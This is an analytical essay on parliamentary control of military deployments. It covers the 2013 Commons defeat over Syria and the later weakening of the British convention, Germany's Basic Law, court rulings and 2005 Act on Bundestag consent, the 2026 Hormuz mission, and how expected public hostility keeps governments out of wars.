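It was not clear how Labour's amendment differed from the government's motion, and a government insider told the BBC that there was "bugger all" between the two positions. Under both texts, the UN inspectors would report and the Commons would vote again before British forces joined in. Neither text ruled out force if the Security Council failed to agree. Kaarbo and Kenealy, two political scientists at the University of Edinburgh, identify two differences. Labour set out the steps at the UN more clearly, and it wanted compelling evidence that the Syrian government was to blame. The opening lines of the amendment, which Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons Debate* (2013) reproduces, express revulsion at the killings without naming a culprit. This was one of Cameron's main objections, along with Labour's failure to attribute the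 deaths to chemical weapons.

Strong calculated that 575 MPs voted at least once that evening, and that none voted for both the motion and the amendment. The motion had 272 supporters and the amendment 220, so 492 MPs, or 86 per cent of those who voted, had voted to keep military action possible. (Some accounts give 490, which does not match the official totals.) The other 83 supported neither text, and not all of them were against force in every circumstance.

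The 83 could defeat the government because the two large groups opposed each other. At most 220 of the 285 votes against the motion came from supporters of Labour's amendment, so at least 65 came from MPs who supported neither the motion nor the amendment. Abstentions do not count against a motion in the Commons, unlike in the Turkish parliament. If the 83 had abstained, Cameron would have won by at least 52 votes.

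Most of the votes against Cameron came from Labour, but he could not have lost without rebels on his own side. Ian Bond's *The Commons vote on Syria* (Centre for European Reform, 2013) counts 30 Conservatives and 9 Liberal Democrats who voted against the motion. Others stayed away. Strong says 39 Conservatives and 17 Liberal Democrats withheld their support. Kaarbo and Kenealy (2016), in *Precedents, parliaments, and foreign policy*, count 10 Liberal Democrat rebels and note that only 31 of the party's 57 MPs voted with the government. The totals vary mainly because the vote was in late August, and it is difficult to tell which absent MPs were protesting and which were on holiday.

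Kaarbo and Kenealy also found one Conservative who formally abstained and 13 who were in London but did not vote for the motion. If those 14 had supported it, the government would have won by 286 to 285.

### Why Cameron lost

Kaarbo and Kenealy compared the conditions that earlier research had linked to strong or weak parliaments with leaders' statements, press reports and the record of the debate. Several did not fit the events of August 2013. Scholars had expected MPs to defer to the government on security, right-wing parties to give a prime minister more freedom, and parliaments to need formal powers to stop a deployment. The coalition also seems to have mattered little. The Liberal Democrats never opposed the motion as a party, although some right-wing Conservatives were already angry at having to share power with them.

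They conclude that the split within the governing parties mattered most, along with poor leadership. Bond found that 26 of the 30 Conservative rebels had also defied Cameron in October 2011 by voting for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Many of them thought Syria was not Britain's problem. Cameron left himself little time to persuade anyone, and the press reported that he and his senior colleagues did not meet many of the wavering MPs in private.

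The effect of public opinion is harder to assess. Only 22 per cent of people in a YouGov poll supported British intervention, and speakers in the debate repeatedly cited such figures. In their first analysis, *The House of Commons’ Vote on British Intervention in Syria* (ISPI, 2014), Kaarbo and Kenealy listed public opinion as one of four causes. They later gave it less weight because most MPs had voted to keep force available, contrary to public opinion. They still think it had indirect effects. It may have encouraged Miliband to oppose the motion, and if the public had wanted strikes, Cameron might have ordered them before seeking Parliament's approval, as he had over Libya.

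Watson, who combined the transcript with interviews, counted 100 mentions of Iraq in the debate. Kaarbo and Kenealy find that some of the lessons MPs drew from Iraq were about policy, for example that small interventions grow into large ones. Most were about how to make the decision: MPs should wait for the inspectors and not take a prime minister's word on secret intelligence. This helps explain why the government gained so little from publishing a letter from the Joint Intelligence Committee and a summary of its legal advice, the same sort of material that had misled MPs in 2003.

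Kaarbo and Kenealy admit that it is difficult to know how many MPs sincerely reasoned from Iraq and how many used it to argue for a position they already held. But they point out that members of every party made the comparison, which would be odd if it had been only a partisan tactic.

Strong focuses more on the bargaining between the parties. He agrees that MPs argued seriously about Britain's role in the world and whether strikes would work, but only about one in ten of those eligible spoke, and just under 90 per cent of those who voted followed their party. He argues that if MPs had voted on the merits, many should have supported both the government's motion and Labour's amendment. He thinks Cameron lost because he failed to make a deal with Labour as well as with his own rebels, and that accepting Labour's amendment would probably have prevented the defeat.

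That inference is a little hasty, because a Labour MP who distrusted Cameron could reasonably prefer a text with stricter conditions and reject the government's. One such MP told Watson that the party saw far more safeguards in its own version. Strong's argument works better against the government, since Cameron said the amendment had "much to commend it" but still asked his MPs to vote it down.

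Kaarbo and Kenealy disagree with Strong less than it seems. The government lost by 13 votes, so seven MPs changing sides would have reversed the result, and better whipping could have been enough. A deal with Labour would also have been enough, whatever the rebels did. Blair won the 2003 Iraq vote easily because the Conservatives voted with him, even though the rebellion on the government side was 100 votes larger than the one over Syria, according to an LSE round-up of reactions.

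Blair had also risked his job. Strong thinks Cameron could not do the same, because a 2011 law had ended the prime minister's power to make a policy vote a vote of confidence in the government. But the law would still have let Cameron threaten to resign. Erdoğan made a similar threat before the Turkish vote of October 2003 and had almost no defections.

Some observers blame the plan itself rather than how the government managed the vote. Ian Anthony of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the government never explained which military actions it had in mind, how they would deter Assad, or what would happen afterwards. Watson similarly concludes that MPs were being pragmatic, not pacifist. The plan's weaknesses probably explain why so many government MPs were unhappy, but they do not explain the final count, since 220 MPs voted for Labour's text, which had no better strategy.

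### The effect on the American plan

On 31 August, two days after the British vote, Obama announced that he would ask Congress to authorise strikes. Neither chamber passed an authorisation. In September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove and destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and the strikes did not take place.

Ulrichsen (2015) argues in *The geopolitical implications of the House of Commons’ decision* that the British vote decisively stopped the momentum towards war. The timing is the best evidence for this. Bond, writing on 4 September, thought it clear that before the Commons voted, the White House had not planned to consult Congress. He suggested that Cameron's defeat had made it harder for Obama to refuse Congress the debate that Parliament had just had. He added that comments from White House officials showed some irritation with the British for starting this.

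The events that followed depended much less on Britain. Obama did not need British aircraft, and France was still willing to join him. Members of Congress had their own doubts about the war and, Strong notes, were no keener on it than MPs were. The disarmament deal needed the consent of Russia and Syria, and the House of Commons had no part in obtaining it.

Even if Cameron had won the vote, Britain could not have taken part that weekend. Obama would have had a sympathetic resolution and a partner asking him to wait for the inspectors, the Security Council and another Commons vote. He would have had to attack without Britain or accept a delay, which would have given Congress time to demand a say. The British defeat probably explains why Obama went to Congress when he did. It is a much weaker explanation for what happened there, and it would be wrong to credit MPs with the disarmament of Syria.

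The vote may have influenced Germany more directly. On 26 August the German foreign minister had said that if the inspectors confirmed the use of chemical weapons, Germany would be among those wanting consequences. After the British vote, Chancellor Merkel's spokesman seemed to rule out any German part in them. Bond doubts that this was a coincidence. His only evidence is the sequence of events, but the influence is plausible because a government that is reluctant to join a coalition finds it easier to stay out once a more willing one has dropped out. If the vote did have this effect, an ally cannot treat the risks of refusal in different parliaments as independent.

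The American government showed its displeasure in small ways. John Kerry, the secretary of state, left Britain out of a list of allies in a speech on 30 August, and the American headquarters for the region reportedly excluded British officers from discussions. A year later the United States began bombing the jihadist group Islamic State in Iraq without waiting for Britain, which joined some weeks later.

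### What became of the convention

Although the vote had no legal force, almost everyone took it as proof that Parliament now controlled the decision to use force. When the LSE asked experts for a response the next day, Dirk Peters of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt predicted that the Commons would have a de facto veto over deployments. Strong wrote in 2014 that Parliament now decided when Britain went to war.

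After the Commons rejected military action in Syria in 2013, Cameron asked MPs in September 2014 to approve strikes on Islamic State in Iraq, and they did. He left out Syria to keep Miliband's support, although polls suggested that voters would have accepted strikes there. In December 2015 he asked MPs to approve strikes in Syria too, and won by 397 to 223, according to The American Conservative's *Britain's Sham Debate on Bombing Syria*.

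| Date | Operation | Did MPs vote before the action? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Invasion of Iraq | Yes | 412 to 149 |
| March 2011 | Air strikes in Libya | No, shortly afterwards | 557 to 13 |
| August 2013 | Proposed strikes on the Syrian government | Yes, on the principle | Lost, 272 to 285 |
| September 2014 | Strikes on Islamic State in Iraq | Yes | Approved |
| August 2015 | Two drone strikes in Syria | No | – |
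| December 2015 | Strikes on Islamic State in Syria | Yes | 397 to 223 |
| April 2018 | Strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites | No | – |
| January 2024 | Strikes on the Houthis in Yemen | No | – |

Even Cameron did not always ask Parliament before using force. In August 2015 he approved two drone strikes on Islamic State members in Syria and told MPs afterwards that he had needed speed and secrecy. According to Kaarbo and Kenealy, the public also learned that year that British pilots had already been bombing targets in Syria alongside the Americans.

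The real break came in April 2018, when Theresa May ordered strikes on Syrian chemical weapons facilities without giving MPs a vote. The operation was very like the one they had stopped in 2013. May said she had to act during the Easter recess. In Parallel Parliament's *Military Action Overseas* (2018), Jeremy Corbyn, by then the Labour leader, accused her of trying to breach the convention. May replied that she was observing it, since in her version ministers needed to consult MPs first only about very large deployments such as the Iraq war, where moving the forces takes weeks.

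By that standard, Cameron would not have needed a vote on Syria, since he never proposed to send ground troops. The votes on Libya and Islamic State would also have been unnecessary. MPs nevertheless declined to censure May. In *How (Not) to Kill a Constitutional Convention*, Strong admits he was wrong to predict that the political damage from bypassing MPs would deter most governments. He concludes that May narrowed the convention, but he does not think she killed it, since she took care to claim that she was following it.

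Rishi Sunak went further in January 2024, when British and American forces attacked the Houthis, who had been firing on ships in the Red Sea. He told MPs that the government had to keep its prerogative powers for emergencies and that their role was to hold him to account. Later that month, a minister told the House of Lords that the decision to consult Parliament beforehand depends on several factors, including the security of British forces and their partners (Parallel Parliament, 2024). A government could use the security of partners as a convenient reason not to consult Parliament before any joint operation.

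The House of Commons Library has tried to turn past practice into a test, which the Institute for Government summarises. MPs should approve an operation in advance if it is offensive or premeditated. They can approve it afterwards if ministers act to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe or protect a critical national interest. But one operation can fit both descriptions. The government presented the Houthi strikes as self-defence, but officials in London and Washington had been considering them for days. May's strikes were premeditated, and she defended them on humanitarian grounds. Ministers can use the test to choose how they describe an operation, but an ally would learn little from it about whether to expect a vote.

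Opinions differ on how much of the convention is left. The Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights' *UK war powers convention now devoid of content* argues that the 2024 strikes showed it to be empty. Daniel Skeffington, in the RUSI commentary, thinks it was always weaker than people supposed. He calls it a practice, meaning that prime ministers follow it when they have good political reasons to, but do not feel bound by it. Blair and Cameron asked Parliament for approval because their positions were weak. May and Sunak, who would probably have won a vote, did not ask for one.

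Several Conservatives who had rebelled in 2013 said in 2018 that they had been wrong, and at least seven Labour MPs indicated that they would have voted with May, enough to matter because her party had no majority. Sunak had a large majority and the support of the Labour leader, Keir Starmer. Neither case shows that a prime minister can fight a war that the Commons opposes. This record would not show military action that governments avoided because they expected MPs to reject it, and Watson thinks that since 2013 fear of losing has led governments to favour operations that need no vote.

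Short operations favour the government. May's was over before MPs could discuss it, and nothing had gone wrong. By then they could only have punished her for it. A campaign lasting months would need MPs' continued tolerance, however the prime minister began it.

In his ten-year review for the Hansard Society, Strong adds that the experience of each generation of MPs matters. In 2013 they argued about whether invading Iraq had been a mistake, but by 2018 they were arguing about the consequences of having stayed out of Syria. This change made a yes more likely even though the Cabinet Manual stayed the same, so an ally that studies only the rules would miss it.

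A law could make votes compulsory, but Strong thinks it would need so many exceptions that arguments about war might move from the Commons to the courts. Skeffington objects that a government with a solid majority could repeal such a law. Neither the existing convention nor May's version of it was written for the decision Starmer faced in 2026, which was whether to let the United States use British bases against Iran. He refused at first and later agreed in part, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026).

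## How German constitutional law limits joining allied operations

A German chancellor must ask parliament (the Bundestag) before sending armed forces abroad, whereas a British prime minister can decide whether to ask. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, also limits what German forces may do even if parliament agrees. These limits are independent, so a unanimous Bundestag could not make a war of aggression lawful, and the government needs a vote even for an operation authorised by a UN resolution.

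### What the armed forces may do

Three articles of the Basic Law limit which operations Germany may join. Article 87a provides for armed forces for defence and allows other uses only where the Basic Law expressly permits them. Article 24(2) lets Germany join "a system of mutual collective security" to keep the peace. Article 26 makes it unconstitutional to act with intent to disturb peaceful relations between nations, especially to prepare a war of aggression.

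Before 1994, most constitutional lawyers thought these articles left little room for missions beyond the defence of Germany and its allies. In 1993 Helmut Kohl's government approved missions in Bosnia and Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats (SPD) sued, and so did the Free Democrats (FDP), who sat in Kohl's cabinet. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) rejected their complaints about the missions themselves. It held that Article 24(2) allows Germany to join a collective security system and to take part in operations that take place within that system and follow its rules, and that Article 87a does not prevent this.

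The Court treats both the UN and NATO as systems of this kind. A defensive alliance can qualify if it is strictly committed to keeping the peace.

A loose coalition of states has no founding treaty that the Bundestag has approved, and often no rules, so Article 24(2) does not obviously cover it. The government would then have to justify the operation as defence. That is easy if someone has attacked Germany or a NATO ally, but lawyers disagree about whether helping any other victim of an attack counts. The 2003 invasion of Iraq would have failed both tests, since neither the Security Council nor NATO had authorised it and Iraq had not attacked anyone. During the 2002 election campaign, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had already ruled out German participation.

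German governments that want to join a coalition have usually found a legal basis. In 1998 the Bundestag approved German participation in NATO air strikes over Kosovo, although the Security Council had not authorised them. In 2015 Germany joined the American-led coalition against Islamic State, which was neither a UN nor a NATO mission. The government relied on a Security Council resolution that urged states to act, on the right of self-defence, and on the EU's mutual assistance clause, which France had invoked after the Paris attacks. The Left Party challenged the mission, but the Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2019 and thought it at least arguable that the EU is also a collective security system.

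That case also shows why the substantive limit is hard to enforce. A parliamentary group that sues the government can assert only the rights of parliament. If the Bundestag has approved the mission, the Court can find those rights intact without deciding whether the war is lawful. The Left Party's predecessor, the PDS, had faced the same problem over Kosovo in 1999.

Soldiers can also bring the legal question to court by refusing orders. Florian Pfaff, an army major, refused in 2003 to work on military software that he feared would support the Iraq war. The Federal Administrative Court sided with him in 2005 and expressed serious doubts about the war's legality. But few officers will risk their careers to test a point of law, so the substantive limit mostly takes effect earlier, when ministry lawyers and MPs ask for an international mandate before anyone drafts a motion.

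### Three judgments on parliament's consent

The Bundestag must normally consent before a Bundeswehr deployment begins. The Basic Law does not state this rule in general terms, but the Constitutional Court inferred it in 1994 from the articles on the armed forces and from German constitutional tradition since 1918. The court described the Bundeswehr as a "parliamentary army", which the constitution does not leave to the government alone.

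A simple majority of the votes cast is enough, so abstentions do not count as they do in Turkey.

The exception for imminent danger also dates from this judgment. The Court did not want the need for a vote to cast doubt on Germany's ability to defend itself and its allies. A government that uses the exception must bring the matter to the Bundestag without delay and recall the forces if the Bundestag demands it. The Bundestag can approve or reject a deployment the government proposes, but it cannot order one itself.

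The 1994 ruling left open what counts as a deployment, and the Iraq war raised the question. In February 2003 Turkey asked its NATO allies for consultations because it feared an Iraqi attack. NATO sent AWACS aircraft, flying radar stations that can also direct fighters, to watch Turkish airspace. Germans made up about a third of the crews. The aircraft flew 105 missions between 26 February and 17 April, all with Germans on board.

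Schröder told the Bundestag that these were routine, strictly defensive flights and needed no vote. The FDP, by then in opposition, disagreed and asked the Bundestag to demand one. The government's majority defeated the motion by 303 to 274, with six abstentions, in effect declining to use parliament's own right to decide. The FDP then sought an emergency order, which the Court refused after weighing the consequences.

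The FDP won five years later, when the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. The government needs the Bundestag's consent once the circumstances of a mission create a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict, even if nobody has fired a shot. If parliament had to wait for the first shot, MPs would be voting on a deployment that had already happened.

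The flights met this test partly because the AWACS aircraft, though unarmed, could guide armed fighters to a target. From 20 March, the day the invasion began, NATO's rules also allowed its forces over Turkey to attack any aircraft with recognisably hostile intent. Iraq had also threatened America's allies in the region.

The Court reserved the right to review such cases in full and said that doubtful ones should be resolved in parliament's favour. It did not accept "alliance routine" as an excuse. The government clearly lost, but the crews had been home for five years by then, and the only remedy was a declaration that the government had been wrong.

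The third judgment concerned a mission that ended before parliament could discuss it. On 26 February 2011, as Libya descended into civil war, two German military aircraft carrying armed soldiers flew 132 people, 22 of them German, out of the desert settlement of Nafurah. The government never asked for the Bundestag's consent, and the Greens went to court.

In September 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled against the Greens. It agreed that the evacuation was an armed deployment and that even a small deployment normally needs the Bundestag's consent, but it accepted that the danger had been imminent. Because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could consider it, a later vote would have had no legal effect, and the government only had to inform parliament promptly and in detail.

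This creates a gap for very short operations, but a German government would have trouble lawfully copying Theresa May's 2018 strikes on Syria, which she ordered without a prior parliamentary vote. The Court can fully review whether the danger was imminent, and a raid that allies have planned for days looks more like a case for a vote.

### How the 2005 Act works

The 1994 judgment left the details to legislation, but the Bundestag and the government worked without such a law for ten years. The Parliamentary Participation Act, which took effect in March 2005, largely put the practice they had developed into law.

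Section 2 of the Parliamentary Participation Act says that armed forces are deployed when soldiers are involved in armed operations or can expect to be. It exempts planning, preparation, and humanitarian aid by soldiers who carry arms only for self-defence. The Act applies only to German forces, so it gives the Bundestag no vote on what the United States does from its air base at Ramstein.

When a mission needs consent, the cabinet sends the Bundestag a motion. Section 3 lists what it must contain:

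- the task and the area of operations
- the legal basis
- the maximum number of soldiers and the capabilities they will bring
- the planned duration
- the expected cost and how the government will pay for it

MPs usually debate the motion twice, with committee work in between. The Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr* explains that the Foreign Affairs Committee takes the lead, while the Defence Committee gives an opinion that carries particular weight. Most mandates last up to a year, and the government needs a new vote to extend them.

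Under section 3, MPs can accept or reject the motion but cannot amend it. This follows from the Court's view that parliament decides whether soldiers go and the government decides how they carry out the mission. If MPs could rewrite the troop numbers or the area of operation, they would be helping to run the mission. The rule also benefits allies, because MPs cannot alter the terms of Germany's contribution after allies have built it into a joint plan.

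The ban on amendments gives the government a bargaining advantage. Suppose most MPs would like to send 1,000 soldiers, would accept 1,500 and would reject anything larger. If they could amend the motion, they would reduce the number to 1,000. Since they cannot, the government can ask for 1,500 and expect approval. In practice the advantage is smaller, because ministers consult the coalition's MPs before the cabinet decides, and MPs can demand changes then. Outsiders see only the finished text, so they have little idea what the government gave up.

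Section 4 allows a shorter procedure for low-intensity deployments that involve few soldiers and do not count as taking part in a war, such as sending a reconnaissance team or a few officers to a UN mission. The government circulates its motion, and consent takes effect automatically unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of MPs ask for a debate within seven days. The government can also use this procedure to extend a mandate without changing its substance.

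Section 8 lets the Bundestag withdraw its consent at any time, but it has apparently never done so. Mandates expire anyway, so a majority that had turned against a mission could decline to renew its mandate.

### How often the Bundestag refuses, and how long it takes

Since 1994 the Bundestag has never rejected a government request to deploy armed forces, and it can act quickly. The table shows the time between the government's motion and the vote for five contested or urgent missions.

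| Mission | Government's motion | Vote | Days | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO air strikes over Kosovo | 12 October 1998 | 16 October 1998 | 4 | 500 to 62 |
| NATO disarmament mission in Macedonia | 23 August 2001 | 29 August 2001 | 6 | 497 to 130 |
| American-led campaign after 11 September | 7 November 2001 | 16 November 2001 | 9 | 336 to 326 |
| International force in Kabul | 21 December 2001 | 22 December 2001 | 1 | 538 to 35 |
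| Coalition against Islamic State | 1 December 2015 | 4 December 2015 | 3 | 445 to 146 |

These votes were the most urgent, so they were probably faster than average. The timings also leave out the bargaining before the cabinet decides, which can take longer than everything that follows. Still, nine days is a short wait for a deployment that takes weeks to prepare, and the Macedonian vote took place during the summer recess. An ally that wants German aircraft overnight will not get them unless it can show imminent danger.

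Most MPs supported the deployment in November 2001, despite the narrow result. After the attacks of 11 September, Schröder had promised the United States "unlimited solidarity". His government then asked to make up to 3,900 soldiers available for the campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The opposition Christian Democrats and FDP were ready to vote yes, so the motion was sure to pass.

Schröder wanted to win with the votes of his own coalition of SPD and Greens. He had needed opposition votes to get the Macedonian mission approved in August, and several Greens were now refusing to support a war in Afghanistan. He therefore combined the motion with a vote of confidence under Article 68 of the Basic Law, so anyone who voted against the deployment would also be voting to bring down the government.

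Tying the deployment to a confidence vote made the vote harder to win in one respect. A deployment needs only a majority of the votes cast, but a chancellor needs a majority of all members to win a confidence vote, which at the time meant 334 votes. The opposition parties favoured the deployment but voted against it because they could not express confidence in Schröder. Eight Greens opposed the mission but did not want to end the coalition, so four of them voted yes and four voted no. Schröder got 336 votes, two more than he needed.

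The threat worked, as Erdoğan's did in Ankara two years later, but Schröder had turned a safe vote into a close one for reasons that had little to do with Afghanistan. The result was therefore a very poor measure of German support for the campaign. The text also included a concession, which an American official might have missed, that German forces would act in countries other than Afghanistan only if those countries' governments agreed.

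As in France, the record of approval is unbroken probably partly because governments don't propose missions they expect parliament to refuse. Ministers first talk to their coalition's MPs and adjust the mission to suit them. If that doesn't win enough support, they don't put the proposal to a vote.

### The Hormuz mission of 2026

After the war on Iran began, European governments offered ships for a multinational mission to secure the Strait of Hormuz. Chancellor Merz said Germany could take part, and *Deutschland verlegt Minensucher vorsorglich ins Mittelmeer* (stol.it) reports that his government was considering minehunters, an escort ship and air reconnaissance. By June, German journalists were treating this as a promise. A headline above *Muss Deutschland jetzt die Straße von Hormus sichern?* (Petersen, 2026) stated that Merz had pledged German participation.

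The government began moving ships long before it had a mandate. In late April the defence ministry announced that it would send the minehunter *Fulda* to the Mediterranean, and the ship left Kiel on 4 May. Boris Pistorius, the defence minister, acknowledged that a mission in the strait would need the Bundestag's consent. He wanted the ships nearby so that Germany would not lose more time after MPs voted.

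In mid-June the United States and Iran reached a deal that was supposed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and the German government seemed to hurry. According to ntv's *Bundesregierung hält Hormus-Mandat bis Freitag für möglich* (2026), a spokesman was optimistic on 15 June that the government could arrange a mandate by that Friday. Two days later, ntv's *Kabinett soll Hormus-Einsatz schon kommende Woche beschließen* (2026) reported that the cabinet planned to decide the following week. Merz said the Bundestag could vote before its summer recess in July.

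MPs were less enthusiastic, including some in the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and SPD. Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the Defence Committee, wanted to see the details of the US-Iran deal first and insisted on a UN resolution or an EU mandate for the mission, according to osna.fm's *German Parliament Demands Clarity on US-Iran Deal Before Approving Gulf Operations*. Officials from the foreign and defence ministries briefed the two committees and stressed the urgency. osna.fm's *German Coalition Stalls Bundeswehr Mandate Amid Debate Over Hormuz Deployment* describes growing resistance in the coalition to a vote before the recess. The SPD, Pistorius's party, still had questions and wanted a careful debate, according to *SPD sieht offene Fragen bei Bundeswehreinsatz in Straße von Hormus* (2026).

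On 18 June the *Fulda* and a support vessel, the *Mosel*, were passing through the Suez Canal on their way to Djibouti. Pistorius said the voyage required no new mandate because it was part of Aspides, the EU naval mission in the Red Sea, which the Bundestag had already approved. Xinhua's *Germany sends naval vessels to Red Sea for possible Hormuz mission* (2026) also gives his conditions for a mine-clearing operation in the Strait of Hormuz. He said it would need a clear basis in international law and the consent of both Iran and Oman, the states on either side of the strait, and would also depend on the American talks with Iran.

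Pistorius made Iran's consent a condition of the German mission, so Iran could stop it just as the Bundestag could. That consent would be hard to get. MarineLink's *Germany Deploys Vessels to the Red Sea For Possible Hormuz Mission* (2026) cites diplomats who said that Tehran strongly opposed any foreign military presence in the Strait of Hormuz.

The substantive limit helps explain the condition. IMI (2026), an antimilitarist research institute, argues that the mission's legal basis was unclear throughout. In its view, the Basic Law required a UN mandate, a NATO mission or an invitation from the states concerned. A Security Council resolution was unlikely, and NATO action in Iranian waters without Iran's agreement might itself have been aggression. If this is right, an invitation was the safest basis left. An EU mandate, which Röwekamp preferred, may have been another basis, but it would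 not have settled whether foreign navies could clear mines in Iranian waters without permission.

The German Aspides mandate was meant to defend shipping against the Houthis, and clearing Iranian mines is a different task. That may explain why the government did not use the mandate all the way to the Strait of Hormuz, although the original EU decision, quoted by Blog der Republik, explicitly includes the strait in its area of operations. After the 2008 judgment, the government would have taken a considerable risk in court by stretching the old mandate. The Bundestag researchers' July paper, *Zur Mandatierung der Beteiligung deutscher bewaffneter Streitkräfte an einer Minenräummission* (2026), examines the existing mandate and alternatives, including a purely national mandate and one based on a new EU decision.

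On 22 June the government's spokesman played down the chance of a vote before the recess, as dpa's *Berlin plays down chances of Hormuz mandate before summer recess* (2026) reported. By 1 July no mission was in sight, and according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Hormus-Hängepartie* (2026), Pistorius was losing patience and did not want to leave his sailors in the heat of Djibouti. Fighting between the United States and Iran then resumed, and on 23 July the defence ministry ordered both ships back to the eastern Mediterranean.

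Hilotin (2026), in *German military to withdraw two vessels from Red Sea*, attributes this withdrawal to diplomatic progress. Sprenger (2026), in *With no Iran war end in sight, Germany pulls back two navy*, cites the announcement in which the ministry called the prospect of a "permissive environment" slim. Sprenger's version is more convincing because hostilities had just broken out again. He adds that the ships' seawater cooling systems did not work well in the warm Gulf of Aden.

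The Bundestag appears never to have voted on a Hormuz mandate. The government had still not decided whether to take part when the ships turned back, and it appears not to have sent parliament a motion afterwards. The Left Party submitted a motion against any deployment. In October the government asked the Bundestag to extend the Aspides mandate, for up to 350 soldiers, but Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Bundeswehreinsatz im Roten Meer*, describes that mandate's purpose as defending ships in the Red Sea against Houthi attacks.

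The other obstacles were enough to stop the mission, although the timing also fits anticipated refusal, since the government went quiet a few days after its own MPs objected. If the Bundestag had voted yes in June, the *Fulda* would still have been waiting for a lasting ceasefire and for Iran's permission when fighting resumed in July. The MPs who wanted to wait turned out to be right about the deal. It would be unfair to blame parliament for the result, though Washington could reasonably complain that Merz had raised expectations too early.

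### Does the rule make Germany unreliable?

Critics of the rule worry most about multinational units. No ally can easily replace a third of an AWACS crew at short notice. In 2003 Schröder's government said repeatedly that it would withdraw the German crew members if Turkey entered the war, which might have crippled the mission just when Turkey most needed it.

In 2011, Germany abstained in the Security Council vote on the use of force in Libya, then withdrew its crews from the NATO aircraft supporting the operation. It sent AWACS crews to Afghanistan instead, to relieve its allies there.

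The 2008 judgment may have made shared units less reliable. In 2003 the government could leave the crews in place without doing anything, but by 2011 it had to ask parliament for a mandate to keep them there, and it did not want to. As European armies share more aircraft and headquarters to save money, one country's refusal to take part disrupts the others more.

A second complaint is that governments accept limits on a mission to get it through parliament. For years German mandates for Afghanistan kept most of the soldiers in Kabul and the north, while allies did much of the heaviest fighting in the south. The Bundestag approved these mandates every time, so a count of refusals would miss the limits that frustrated allied commanders who wanted help in Kandahar.

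Defenders of the rule reply that it has never stopped a mission that a German government asked for. In the best-known refusals, over Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, the government itself decided to stay out. Schröder and Angela Merkel would presumably have done so even without the rule. A mandate may also make a commitment last longer, because the parties that voted for it share the blame if it goes wrong. German soldiers stayed in Afghanistan for almost 20 years, through repeated votes, even as the public grew more sceptical.

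In 2008 the Constitutional Court accepted part of the critics' case, noting that parliament cannot depart on its own from what governments have agreed in NATO without causing political damage. But it drew the opposite conclusion. Because governments dominate decisions inside an alliance and put one another under pressure, the Court thought it all the more important for parliament to decide whether soldiers fight. In effect, the judges worried more about allies drawing Germany into a war (entrapment) than about allies withdrawing their support (abandonment).

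In 2012 two Christian Democrat MPs, Andreas Schockenhoff and Roderich Kiesewetter, proposed that the Bundestag approve shared European units once a year and keep the right to recall German soldiers. Two years later the governing coalition set up a commission to review how parliament approves military deployments. Volker Rühe, Kohl's defence minister at the time of the 1994 judgment, chaired it. The Greens and the Left Party refused to take part because they suspected the coalition wanted to weaken parliament.

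The Rühe Commission reported in June 2015, and its proposals were milder than the Greens and the Left had feared. It recommended keeping the rule that parliament must consent to each deployment. Germans serving in permanent NATO or EU headquarters would normally not need a mandate, and the law would define more clearly which missions, such as training in safe areas, do not need one. The government would also report every year on the shared units that depend on German soldiers, and the Bundestag would debate the report, so MPs would know in advance which allies they would let down by refusing consent.

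The annual report would have had no legal force, and its effect would have depended on whether MPs felt bound by a debate held months earlier. It was still a sensible response to the AWACS problem, because the damage there comes mostly from surprise. In 2016 the coalition introduced a bill based on the commission's work, but the Bundestag never passed it.

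## How public opinion stops a government before any vote

Most governments that expect to lose a vote on joining a war never hold one. They decline the ally's request, or make sure the ally never makes one, and give some other reason. Anyone who suspects that a government held back because it expected to lose has to infer this from what it said and did at the time.

### How an unpopular war threatens a government

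The most obvious threat to a government that joins an unpopular war is losing the next election. But voters may have to wait years for that election, and by then they may care more about something else. The threat is strongest shortly before an election and weakest for a leader who does not plan to stand again.

Members of parliament can also fear for their own seats when the government is safe. British MPs' votes follow opinion in their constituencies to a moderate degree, even after allowing for party. A prime minister with a small majority has to worry about a few nervous members. In countries such as Spain, where party leaders draw up the candidate lists, members have more reason to fear their leaders than local voters. Turkish deputies had a similar reason to obey their leaders in 2003, but they voted in secret.

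A coalition party can do more damage than individual rebels, because it can leave the government. *Fighting the War at Home*, by Dimitriu and de Graaf, describes how this ended the Dutch mission in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The Netherlands had kept about 2,000 troops there from 2006 and lost 25 people. When NATO asked the Dutch to stay longer, Prime Minister Jan Peter Balkenende's Christian Democrats wanted to discuss the request, but their Labour partners bitterly opposed an extension. On 20 February 2010 the Labour leader, Wouter Bos, resigned from the government, which ended both the coalition and the mission. Labour could block the extension without a vote, even though Dutch law only obliged the government to inform parliament about such deployments. In Italy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), a vote in February 2007 on renewing the Afghan mission led to the temporary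 collapse of Romano Prodi's government.

National polls can be misleading when a small party holds a coalition together, because the views of that party's own voters matter most. A war with 45 per cent support nationally may have almost none among the junior partner's voters.

### Telling fear from disagreement

A government that stays out of an unpopular war may fear its voters or agree with them. Suppose it puts a value *V* on joining, counting everything except domestic politics: the merits of the war, its legality, the risk of retaliation and the ally's gratitude. Let *C* be the political damage it expects at home from joining. It joins if *V* is greater than *C*.

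In anticipated refusal, a government stays out of a military action that it would have joined if its voters hadn't minded. This happens when the value it places on joining, *V*, is positive but smaller than the political harm it expects from voters' hostility, *C*. If *V* is zero or negative, the government would have stayed out anyway, so the voters' hostility made no difference.

Nobody can observe *V* or *C* directly, but some evidence helps. Private papers may show that ministers wanted to join. A government may become more willing to join after an election, or it may give the ally quiet help that voters are unlikely to notice. Its record on other wars may also show whether it applies its stated objection consistently. If a cabinet cites international law only when a war is unpopular, it is probably worried about something else.

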